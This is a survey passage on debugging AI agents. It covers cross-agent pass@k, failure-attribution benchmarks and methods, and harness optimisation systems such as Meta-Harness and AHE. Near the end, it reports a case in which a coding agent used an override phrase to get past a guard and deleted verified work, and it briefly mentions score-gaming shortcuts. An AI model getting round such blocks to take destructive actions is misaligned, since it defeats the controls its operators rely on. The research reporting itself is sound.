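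### Cross-agent pass@k

The reason to give agents different tools is that each agent may solve tasks the other can't. To test this, Magnuson and colleagues needed a version of pass@k for runs by different agents, which they call pass_X@k.

Suppose k agents each try a task n times, and agent m succeeds cₘ times. If one picks a run by agent m at random, the chance of picking a failure is (n − cₘ)/n. The agents' runs are independent, so the chance of picking a failure from every agent is the product of these fractions. The chance that at least one picked run succeeded is therefore

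pass_X@k = 1 − [(n − c₁)/n] × … × [(n − cₖ)/n]

For one shell agent and one debugger agent with three runs each, this becomes

pass_X@2 = 1 − (3 − c_shell)(3 − c_debugger)/9

If each agent solved the task once in three runs, the result is 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. This cross-agent estimate is correct on average because the two failure rates come from separate runs, and the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. The same calculation with a single agent gives estimates that are too low on average, because it squares a failure rate from one set of runs and so counts any chance error in that rate twice.

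A little algebra also shows when a mixed pair is worth having. For a given task, let s be the shell agent's true chance of success and d the debugger agent's. A mixed pair fails with probability (1 − s)(1 − d) and two shell runs fail with probability (1 − s)², so the advantage of the mixed pair on that task is

(1 − s)² − (1 − s)(1 − d) = (1 − s)(d − s)

This average over the benchmark is positive only if the debugger agent does better than the shell agent on the tasks where the shell agent tends to fail. A debugger agent that is worse overall can still be useful alongside the shell agent if it is good at those tasks. For these two models, the average was negative.

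### Why single runs mislead

The table also shows how much two runs of the same agent can differ. With Nemotron, adding a second shell run raised the success rate from 56.7% to 62.7%, so on average the second run solved about 30 tasks, out of 500, that the first had missed. With GPT-OSS it solved about 40. If two agents with different tools differed this much, the variation between runs could be mistaken for evidence that each tool suits different tasks.

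With Nemotron, a debugger run solved only about 18 tasks that a shell run had missed, and with GPT-OSS it solved 16 or 17. Another shell run would have added more, so the 18 tasks are not a good reason to use both agents.

Wang and colleagues report that InspectCoder fixed 33 programs that four other methods didn't, but they ran each method only once. Another run of LDB might have fixed some of the 33.

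Magnuson and colleagues had run into the same difficulty. In a pilot study with one run per agent, the debugger agent with Nemotron solved 285 tasks and the shell agent 278. They attribute much of the pilot's apparent result to chance, which is reasonable for a gap of seven tasks, about the usual variation between runs. But between the pilot and the main study, the debugger agent's score fell by 7.4 points with Nemotron and 11.9 with GPT-OSS, while its three main runs had standard deviations of only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The shell agent's scores barely changed, so something in the debugger agent's setup probably changed as well.

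The main study is also limited to two open-weight models, one debugger and one programming language. Both models may have been trained far more with shells than with debuggers. Nvidia lists SWE-bench Verified among the sources of Nemotron's training data, so some of that training may have been on the same tasks. SWE-PDB suggests that training could change the result. The benchmark also has few of the complicated bugs for which programmers most often want a debugger. Only 22 of the official fixes touch three or more files, and only eight are longer than 100 lines.

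### Debuggers in products

Developers can already connect agents to ordinary debuggers. JetBrains' *Agentic debugging*, a help page for the programming environment IntelliJ IDEA 2026.2, describes how to let outside agents such as Claude and Codex control the environment's debugger. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. They can start a session, set breakpoints, step through code, inspect variables and evaluate expressions. JetBrains recommends this for faults that are hard to see in the source code and logs, such as a wrong value that appears only while the program runs.

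Claude Sonnet 4.5 called Garg and Huang's debugging subagent on only 8% of Python tasks when its use was optional, so making a debugger available may not be enough. A user who wants the agent to use one may have to ask it to or, as Garg and Huang did, block editing until the agent has used the debugger.

Other tools give agents information that a debugger isn't designed to collect. A debugger shows a program's state at one moment, so it is poorly suited to finding out why an application starts slowly. The logs and performance metrics that Lopopolo's team at OpenAI gave Codex work better for such problems, and Chrome's developer tools let Codex check what the user would see.

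### When the program is a plan

A debugger can run a plan written as code. In the *Blow Out* program, a breakpoint just before the second search would let a model print both queries and see that both searches were for the same thing. A failed assertion in AdaPlanner works similarly, but returns only a short status report on a condition the model anticipated.

Plans that call language models are harder to debug this way than the programs in these experiments. ADI reran the program about five times per task to collect its records, which works if the program does the same thing each time. The *Blow Out* program might write a different summary or query on every run, so a debugger would have to save the model's outputs and reuse them. A breakpoint would also show only the prompt and the reply, so the debugging model would still have to work out why the prompt produced a useless query.

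*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger for an agent's own run. It presents the run as a conversation between the model, the agent's program and its tools, and lets a developer pause and change it. Adding it to three existing agents required editing 39 to 42 lines of code in each. Users rated their frustration at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for conventional tools. The users were all human, so the study doesn't show that a model could debug its own run this way.

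A text plan such as a to-do list can't run in a debugger, but the experiments are still relevant to such plans because debugging can itself be a long task that needs a plan. InspectCoder's inspector took an average of 33 actions per program on BigCodeBench and 72 on LiveCodeBench. When a repair failed, it had typically spent more of its actions looking at values and fewer trying out changes. InspectCoder and Debug2Fix both divide the work between an agent that investigates and an agent that edits. The researchers designed that division, and the models decided only what to examine and change.

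## Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong

A debugger shows the values inside a program, but not which of an agent's decisions made a run fail. The trace records those decisions, and *failure attribution* means reading it to identify the step and the agent that caused the failure. Most research on this concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Typically, an orchestrator plans the work and sends instructions to agents that browse the web, read files or write code.

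### A mistake that surfaces six steps later

Suppose such a team has to find a museum's ticket revenue per visitor in 2019. The museum had 400,000 visitors in 2018 and 500,000 in 2019, and it earned €6 million from tickets in 2019, so the right answer is €12. This invented run takes ten steps:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Plans the task and asks for the 2019 figures |
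| 2 | Browser | Finds the museum's annual reports |
| 3 | Browser | Opens the 2019 report |
| 4 | Browser | Copies the visitor number from the 2018 column: 400,000 |
| 5 | Browser | Copies the 2019 ticket revenue: €6 million |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Sends both numbers to the analyst |
| 7 | Analyst | Writes code that divides revenue by visitors |
| 8 | Analyst | Runs the code and gets €15 |
| 9 | Checker | Repeats the division and approves the result |
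| 10 | Orchestrator | Answers €15 |

The mistake is at step 4, but nothing looks wrong until someone compares the answer at step 10 with the correct one. Steps 7 and 8 don't need fixing, because the calculation is right for the numbers the analyst received.

Real traces can be more misleading, because an early mistake may cause later steps that look worse than the mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this *downstream contamination*. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agents spent the later steps trying to recover. Someone scanning that trace would probably notice the failed recovery before the click.

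### The decisive error step

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at that step, with all the earlier steps unchanged. The mistake is *decisive* if

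Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

This is a counterfactual test, since it concerns a run that didn't happen. If several mistakes pass it, the *decisive error step* is the earliest one. In the museum run, correcting step 4 gives 500,000 visitors and an answer of €12. Step 9 arguably passes too, since a checker that reopened the report would have caught the wrong number, but step 4 is the decisive error step because it comes first.

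The result of the test depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues correct the later actions too. Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in every failed run decisive, even a harmless one, because nothing could go wrong after it. In practice, their annotators looked for mistakes that led directly to the failure. In most later papers, the agents continue from the corrected step and may make new mistakes.

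### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs on questions that require web browsing and other tools. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question. These *generated* runs have at most ten steps each. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a system of five *hand-crafted* agents, and average about 52 steps.

Three experts divided the runs among themselves and recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for each. They marked the labels they were unsure of, which were 15% to 30% of the total, and discussed them until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. The whole process took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. Nobody carried out the corrected runs, so the labels are the experts' careful opinions about what would have happened.

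Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the step:

- **Whole log.** The model reads the complete trace and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Halving.** The model chooses the half of the trace that contains the mistake, then half of that half, until one step remains.

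The table shows how often each method agreed with the experts when the model didn't have the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent, generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, generated | Step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

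On the generated runs, all three methods identified the right step less often than a random choice would. With the correct answer in the prompt, accuracy rose to 25.5% for step-by-step reading and 24.0% for halving. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the responsible agent, probably because the model could compare what all the agents had done.

Some of the errors came from the prompt. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, numbered the steps in the log and added reminders of the annotators' rules to the prompt. With the correct answer available, these changes raised GPT-4o's whole-log accuracy on the hand-crafted runs from 6% to 24%.

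Unreliable attributions can still be useful when combined across many runs. All three methods attributed more decisive errors to the web-browsing agent than to any other agent in the hand-crafted system, which agrees with the experts' labels. That may be enough for a developer to decide which part of a program to revise first.

### Following an error through the trace

Later methods try to separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do this in four stages:

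1. A model describes how the task should go, using the question, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong answer. It doesn't see the steps in between, because a run built on a false number can look consistent throughout. It then summarises the trace at several levels of detail and lists suspicious steps.
2. It labels how the suspicious steps are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error. Steps whose effects never reached the answer drop out.
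3. It keeps the three strongest candidates and judges whether correcting each one would have led to the right answer. It chooses the earliest that passes.
4. It compares that step with its neighbours, up to two steps away, and argues for and against each.

In the museum run, the second stage should show that the calculation at step 7 uses the number from step 4, so the search would move back to the copying mistake.

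With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT identified the right step in 46.0% of the generated runs and 25.9% of the hand-crafted ones. With DeepSeek V3.2, it did so in 38.0% and 29.1%. CHIEF, an earlier method that traces errors back through a causal graph, reached at most 37.3% on the generated runs and 17.0% on the hand-crafted ones with the same models.

Most of this progress is in identifying the exact step rather than getting close to it. On hand-crafted runs, FALAT came within five steps of the labeled step 43% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-4o had already reached 43% in 2025 by reading the whole log.

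*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses two graphs. The first links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it used. The model marks suspicious steps in this graph, then draws a second graph that traces where each error came from and what later steps did with it. In a final prompt, the model compares the candidates.

In one run, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. Step 12 retrieved a table with the right information. At step 16, an agent left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth, and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, which was just below it. Step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. Since the table was correct, DeFA traced the fault to step 16, as the experts had.

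Across all 184 runs, DeFA identified the right step 48.9% to 52.7% of the time, depending on which of three models it used. That was 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points better than the strongest of seven other methods using the same model. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between errors from the final prompt but kept the same candidates and evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

The labelled step was among DeFA's final candidates in 83.2% of runs, which means many of its mistakes come from picking the wrong candidate. Long runs are still difficult, and DeFA picked the labelled step in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps.

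A plain prompt is also often only one step off when it picks the wrong step. With GLM-5.2, the whole-log method identified the right step in 17.9% of runs and came within one step in 46.7%, compared with 52.7% and 57.1% for DeFA. An answer that is one step off can still mislead a developer, since the neighbouring step may belong to another agent.

### Signals inside the model

Expert labels are expensive, so Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues looked for the faulty step in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads the trace. Their method, SOAP, starts from a collection of failed runs with no labels on the steps. Most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, so the common patterns in the activations mainly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP picks out a range of these patterns and gives each step a score

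S = 1 / (q + ε)

where q measures how strongly the step's activations match the chosen patterns, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step that matches them poorly gets a high score.

This score alone would often select a late symptom, so SOAP passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

revised score of step i = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Here Bᵢ is a weighted average of the later steps' scores. The weights come from how strongly the model attended to step i when it processed each later step. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction.

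With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, SOAP identified the right step in 47.6% of the generated runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. The correction for later steps accounts for 8.5 points of the first result but about one point of the second. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as γ, so SOAP isn't entirely label-free. They tested on half of the benchmark, so the hand-crafted result comes from only 29 runs.

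In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models contain information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activations at the end of each step and scores how likely that step is to be faulty. With Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting methods identified the right step in 14.3% of the generated runs, and the probe did so in 47.6%.

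They then tried to use this information to change the model's answer. Some attention heads, which select the earlier text a model draws on, tend to focus on the faulty step. Others have a large effect on the step number the model writes. *Grafting* gives the second group a signal favouring the step that the first group focuses on. It raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the generated runs to 30.2%.

These results don't prove that the model had already identified the faulty step. The probe learned from labelled runs, whereas the prompts contained no labelled examples, so the probe may have learned what faulty steps usually look like or where they tend to occur. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that this is a real risk. On the benchmarks it examined, predictors that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. Models trained on one benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by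 41 points, but they had learned to rely on where a certain agent's reasoning stopped. Adding more reasoning after that point reduced their accuracy by up to 99 points.

### The best figures in late 2026

Another method, EMFA, follows errors through a trace and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The table below shows EMFA's results from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The last column averages each pair of scores, weighted by the benchmark's 126 generated and 58 hand-crafted runs, for a rough comparison with DeFA.

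| Method and model | Step, generated | Step, hand-crafted | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 43.9% |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47.1% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7% |

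DeFA has the highest overall figure, GPT-5.6 Terra has the highest on generated runs, and Opus 4.8 has the highest on hand-crafted runs. These figures are only roughly comparable because the methods use different models, and Zheng and colleagues, who tested the plain prompts, used about half of the runs. Opus 4.8's result on hand-crafted runs corresponds to 11 correct answers out of 28, so one more would add 3.6 points.

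Researchers also get different results for the same method. On hand-crafted runs, CHIEF scores 29.3% in Liao and colleagues' table but at most 17.0% in Rafi and colleagues' tests. Liao and colleagues also list FALAT at 38.0% on generated runs, below its best result of 46.0%.

Recent models given plain prompts do about as well as older or smaller models using most of the specialised methods, so better models probably account for part of the improvement since 2025. The method also matters, since DeFA outperformed competing methods with all three models.

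Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. DeFA identified the right step in 80.3% of 300 text-only runs, compared with 69.7% for the whole-log prompt using the same model. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed. This gives stronger evidence about the cause than an expert's opinion. However, a planted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes, and some runs have more than one accepted answer.

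### Changing the suspected step and replaying the run

Agreement with a label shows only that the model and the experts have the same opinion. Ma and colleagues test a diagnosis by acting on it. Their system, DoVer, works as follows:

1. It divides the trace into *trials*, each of which begins when the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. For each trial, a model names a suspected step and explains what went wrong.
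3. The model writes an edit to the orchestrator's plan or to one of its instructions.
4. DoVer restores the state saved just before that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. If most replays fail even though the agents followed the edit, the diagnosis is partly validated if the agents made clear progress and refuted if they didn't. The remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't or didn't carry out the edit.

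| Tasks | Trials | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The success rate per replay was 17.6% on each of the two harder sets and 27.5% on the easiest. It was 49.0% for a different group of agents on maths problems.

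One refuted diagnosis concerned a question about train passengers. The model decided that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, although the agent had already opened it. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases.

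Having a model criticise the final answer and revise it didn't rescue any of the 26 failed GAIA runs in the all-levels set, even when the agents could act for another round. By then, the run had usually moved too far from the original mistake.

Replay is still an imperfect test. The main experiments had no replays without an edit, which would have shown how many runs succeed by chance on a second try. The result also depends on the quality of the edit, so a run may succeed after a wrong diagnosis or fail after a correct one. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) adds that later steps can change for reasons unrelated to the edit, so its replay test changes only what the agent sees at the decision in question.

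AgentDebug, a 2025 system by Kunlun Zhu and colleagues, also finds a critical error and feeds a correction back to the agent. Ma and colleagues consider it similar to DoVer but less focused on teams of agents. Deng and colleagues tested the diagnostic part of AgentDebug's successor, AgentDebugX, which identified the right step in 36.4% to 39.1% of the Who&When runs.

### ProbeAgent: testing an explanation on new tasks

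Replay tests whether an edit would have fixed one run. A developer who wants to revise the program also needs to know whether the agent will make the same mistake again. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by turning an explanation into new tasks.

Suppose an agent calculates a total correctly but stops without saving the report the user asked for. ProbeAgent records the omission, the stage where it occurred, the condition that seems to trigger it and a possible correction. It then builds *sibling tasks* that keep the trigger and change the rest. For example, a spreadsheet analysis might become a database query that also requires the agent to save its result. The same agent attempts these tasks, and a model judges whether it repeats the mistake.

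ProbeAgent attributes the mistake to the agent's behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings tested, and classifies it as specific to the task if it recurs in none. Either verdict requires testing at least three siblings. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. Among the rest, the mistake recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings for 20 explanations, in a smaller share for 26 and in none for 48.

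If the mistake doesn't recur, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right and the mistake rare. Recurrence doesn't prove that the mistake caused the original failure, because ProbeAgent doesn't apply the correction and rerun the task. But recurrence does suggest where a lasting change might help. For example, if an agent repeatedly fails to save its output file, a developer could have the harness check for the file before the agent stops.

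The new tasks need careful checking too. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates. A separate reviewing model then rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The most common fault was a shortcut that made it possible to pass without doing the intended work.

### From a correct diagnosis to a repair

By definition, a decisive error has a correction that would have saved the run, but these experiments don't directly show whether a model can find it. Ma and colleagues scored repairs without checking each diagnosis against a label, so they don't report a success rate for correct diagnoses alone. Of the 234 diagnoses in the DoVer table, 49 (21%) led to an edit that worked in at least two of three replays. The rate for correct diagnoses is probably higher, since this figure includes the wrong ones.

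Agents that debug ordinary code can also fail to fix a bug after correctly diagnosing it. Garg and Huang's main agent, for example, wrote wrong fixes after its debugging subagent gave it correct answers.

There is better evidence that diagnoses help with later tasks. Deng and colleagues took Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past runs into written instructions, and replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA's. They developed the instructions on 100 spreadsheet tasks and tested them on another 100. Accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original system in four settings, and the largest gain was from 63% to 78%. Both versions started from the same tasks, so extra training tasks don't explain the gain. The experiment doesn't show how many of the diagnoses were correct.

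### When several steps are decisive

The main objection to this research is that a failed run may have no single cause. Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 Who&When runs from Magentic-One on GAIA and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, each with its own mistake. In five, the fault lay between two agents. For example, an orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven, including some already counted, the reviewers found no clear mistake at the labelled step.

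GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the labels Ma and colleagues considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. Bad labels may explain much of this gap, though the uncertain runs may also be harder. The reviewers had compared the models' answers with the labels, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels that the models' answers didn't match.

Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, which identifies a single step in every run, but that step isn't always the best one to repair. In the museum run, correcting step 4 fixes one misread number. Having the checker reopen the source at step 9 would fix this run and also catch other copying mistakes in future runs.

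Rafi and colleagues define the target more broadly as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right answer. This covers a run in which two mistakes both need fixing. It doesn't give a single answer in the museum case, where correcting either of two steps would be enough, because each step is a smallest set by itself. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) has annotators mark every step that contributed to the failure. For example, if an agent repeats a search that has already failed, they mark each repetition.

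Some failures have no decisive action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies τ-bench, whose tasks end with a check of a database. Runs can be replayed exactly, so a program can search for the first database change that made the correct final state unreachable. Most of the failed runs contained no such change. The agent had instead left out a necessary step, and that omission has no obvious place in the trace.

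*ReplayRCA* (2026) replays the run with the proposed change, and a program checks whether the outcome improves. A diagnosis gets credit for any change that works, even if the step isn't the earliest cause, so a run can have more than one correct label. In the museum run, steps 4 and 9 could both count as correct. This suits a developer who wants a working repair, but it gives less information about how the failure began.

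## Models that rewrite the program around them

Ought's developers read the traces, found the failing subtask and rewrote it themselves. In harness optimisation, a coding agent does this work and tests each change on tasks with known answers.

Earlier optimisers changed less of the program or used less evidence. DSPy (2023) keeps the program's structure fixed and searches for better instructions and worked examples for its model calls. TextGrad (2024) has a model criticise a result, then uses the criticism to rewrite the prompt or code that produced it. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024), a model programs new agents, drawing on its earlier designs. GEPA (2025) uses traces of the program's runs but mainly revises prompts.

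### Meta-Harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, published in March, let a coding agent rewrite the whole harness. They think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. Suppose a fixed model runs a task x with a harness H. The run produces a trace τ, which gets a score r(τ, x). The search looks for the harness

H* = arg max_H E[r(τ, x)]

which is the one with the highest average score on tasks of that kind. Nobody can run every possible task, so the program estimates the average from a sample called the search set. The search works as follows:

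1. The program runs a few existing harnesses on the search set and saves the code, scores and traces of each in a separate folder.
2. A coding agent looks through the folders and writes one or more new harnesses.
3. A quick test discards any that don't run.
4. The program runs the rest on the search set, saves the results in new folders and returns to step 2.

A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The coding agent is Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and no rule determines which earlier harness it starts from.

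One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than fits in the agent's context. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA had about 8,000 tokens to work with and TextGrad about 15,000. Their agent searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which finds lines containing specified text. In the hardest setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. Of the files it read, 41% were code from earlier harnesses and 40% were traces.

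| Domain | Comparison | Comparison's score | Discovered harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | ACE | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Olympiad maths, average of five models | No retrieval | 34.1% | 38.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 | Terminus-KIRA, built by hand | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Haiku 4.5 | Goose, built by hand | 35.5% | 37.6% |

The classification result is the strongest. The model receives labelled examples one at a time and must then classify new ones, for instance by matching a case description to one of 215 criminal charges. The discovered harness lists the possible labels, shows a relevant example of each, and adds pairs of similar examples with different labels. It used less than a quarter as much context as ACE, which builds up written advice. On nine datasets not used in the search, it scored 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

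Another harness from the same search changed the steps so that the model first drafts an answer. The program then retrieves five past examples with the drafted label and five with other labels, and the model decides whether to keep its draft. This harness scored 40.1%, about the same as ACE, with a much shorter prompt.

For maths, the search produced a program that sorts problems into four types and retrieves solved examples differently for each. The program gained 4.7 percentage points, but a standard method that fetched the five most similar problems gained 4.0. Lee and colleagues call all five models held out, but they had used one of them to select the harness.

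On Terminal-Bench 2, the search and the final measurement used the same 89 tasks, so the scores may partly reflect a harness fitted to those tasks. The harness also leads Terminus-KIRA, where the search started, by only one or two tasks.

Lee and colleagues tested what evidence the coding agent needs by repeating the classification search with less information. In every version, the agent could read the code and scores of the earlier harnesses.

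| Additional evidence | Median accuracy of the new harnesses | Best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median harness written with raw traces scored higher than the best one written without them. These scores are on the search set, apparently from one search per version, but a 15-point gap is hard to dismiss. Extra attempts alone don't explain it, since independent rewrites of the starting program reached at most 44.2% with the same number of evaluations.

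### Six failed repairs

The log of a Terminal-Bench search shows how the agent used this evidence. The starting harness solved 64.4% of the tasks. In the first round, the agent noticed stray marker text in the terminal output and removed it. In the second, it also removed a confirmation step that made agents recheck finished work. Both versions included a new instruction to clean up before finishing, and they solved 58.9% and 57.8% of the tasks.

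In the third round, the agent compared the two failures and saw that both included the clean-up instruction. It concluded that the instruction had led agents to delete files they still needed. It restored the original prompt, kept the less risky code changes and scored 63.3%, still about one task below the starting point. Separating the prompt change from the code changes was good debugging practice, and it required looking at more than one earlier attempt.

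The next three repairs failed too. In one, the agent found that running a check after declaring a task complete reset a flag, so the harness required the whole completion checklist again. On one task, agents had spent 30 to 60 steps in this loop after effectively solving the problem. Removing the reset fixed a real fault, but the overall score fell again.

In the seventh round, the agent added a step before the existing ones, which it left unchanged. The harness now runs a command that lists the available files, programming languages and package managers, and puts the result in the first prompt. Models had been spending two to four turns finding this out. The new harness was the best of the search and did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks.

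### Agentic Harness Engineering

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE), published in April, added a way to check the agent's diagnoses. For every edit, the agent has to predict which tasks will improve and which might get worse. It can edit seven kinds of file:

- the system prompt, which gives general instructions
- descriptions of the tools
- the code of the tools
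- middleware, which is code that runs before or after a model or tool call
- skills, which are instructions the model loads when it needs them
- settings for subagents
- long-term memory, which holds lessons from earlier runs

The starting harness had only a shell tool and a short prompt. Each round then goes through these steps:

1. The solver attempts all 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks twice.
2. The program compares the results with the predictions from the previous round and reverts edits that didn't work.
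3. A trace-reading agent, the Agent Debugger, writes a report on each task and an overview of them all.
4. An editing agent reads the reports and changes the harness. With each edit it records the evidence, the suspected cause and its predictions.
5. Git saves each edit separately, so the program can undo one without losing the others.

The editing agent can't change the verifier or the model's settings, which rules out some easy ways of gaming the score.

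Over ten rounds, the success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, or 13 more successes in 178 runs. OpenAI's Codex harness scored 71.9% and ACE 68.9%. The 77.0% figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best round and was measured on the same tasks the agent had been studying.

Lin and colleagues then tested the finished harness, without changing it, on SWE-bench Verified and with models from three other families. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of the 500 tasks, two more tasks than the starting harness (75.2%), and used 12% fewer tokens. With the other models, the gains were 5.1 to 10.1 percentage points. Those tests reused the original 89 tasks, so they show that the edits help more than one model, but not that they help with new tasks.

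To see which edits mattered, the researchers put one kind at a time into the starting harness.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| With all of them | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks it did worse than the memory alone. Lin and colleagues attribute this to several components requiring similar checks at the end of a task, which uses up turns. Each edit may have addressed a real failure, but nobody had diagnosed the problems the edits caused together.

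The new system prompt lowered the score when used alone. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of such systems, includes a small test that suggests one reason. An optimiser wrote a rule that a coding agent must not finish without a tested change. On tasks from a new repository, the number of runs that finished without a tested change rose from three in 20 to six in 20. The number fell to zero in another harness, which had code that checked for a successful test before letting the agent finish, along with other edits.

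### One edit from trace to verdict

One Terminal-Bench task shows how an AHE edit develops. The agent must set up a Git repository and a web server that publishes a page from it. The verifier then requests the page from outside.

By the fourth round, the reports showed that agents in several tasks had produced a working result, checked it and then destroyed it while cleaning up. The editing agent added a rule to the prompt and a guard to the shell tool. After a successful final check, the guard records which files the check depended on and blocks commands that would delete them. An agent can override the block by adding a special phrase to the command. The editing agent predicted that these changes would fix the web-server task, among others. In the next round, two of the others recovered, but the web-server task recovered only partly.

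By the seventh round, the web-server task was failing in both attempts. In the trace, the agent set everything up correctly and loaded the page. It then deleted the page and reset the repository, reasoning that this would leave things clean for grading. The guard had flagged both commands as harmful, but they ran because the agent had added the override phrase. The verifier's request returned a "not found" error.

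The editing agent identified the override as the loophole and changed the guard so that no phrase could permit deleting checked results outside the temporary folder. It predicted that the web-server task and another Git task would recover. In the next evaluation, the agent working on the web-server task tried the same clean-up in both attempts. The tool blocked the deletion, the agent left the page in place, and both attempts passed. The other Git task also recovered.

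The trace is better evidence for this diagnosis than the overall success rate, because it shows the guard blocking the action that had caused the failure. The success rate rose from 73.0% to 77.0% in that round, but a second edit took effect at the same time, so it's not clear how much each edit contributed.

### How well the editor predicted its results

Most edits don't come with such a clear trace, so the predictions are useful as a broader test. In the table, *precision* is the share of predicted changes that happened, and *recall* is the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted. The figures are averages over nine rounds.

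| Prediction | Precision | Recall | Precision of random choice | Recall of random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would improve | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Tasks that would get worse | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

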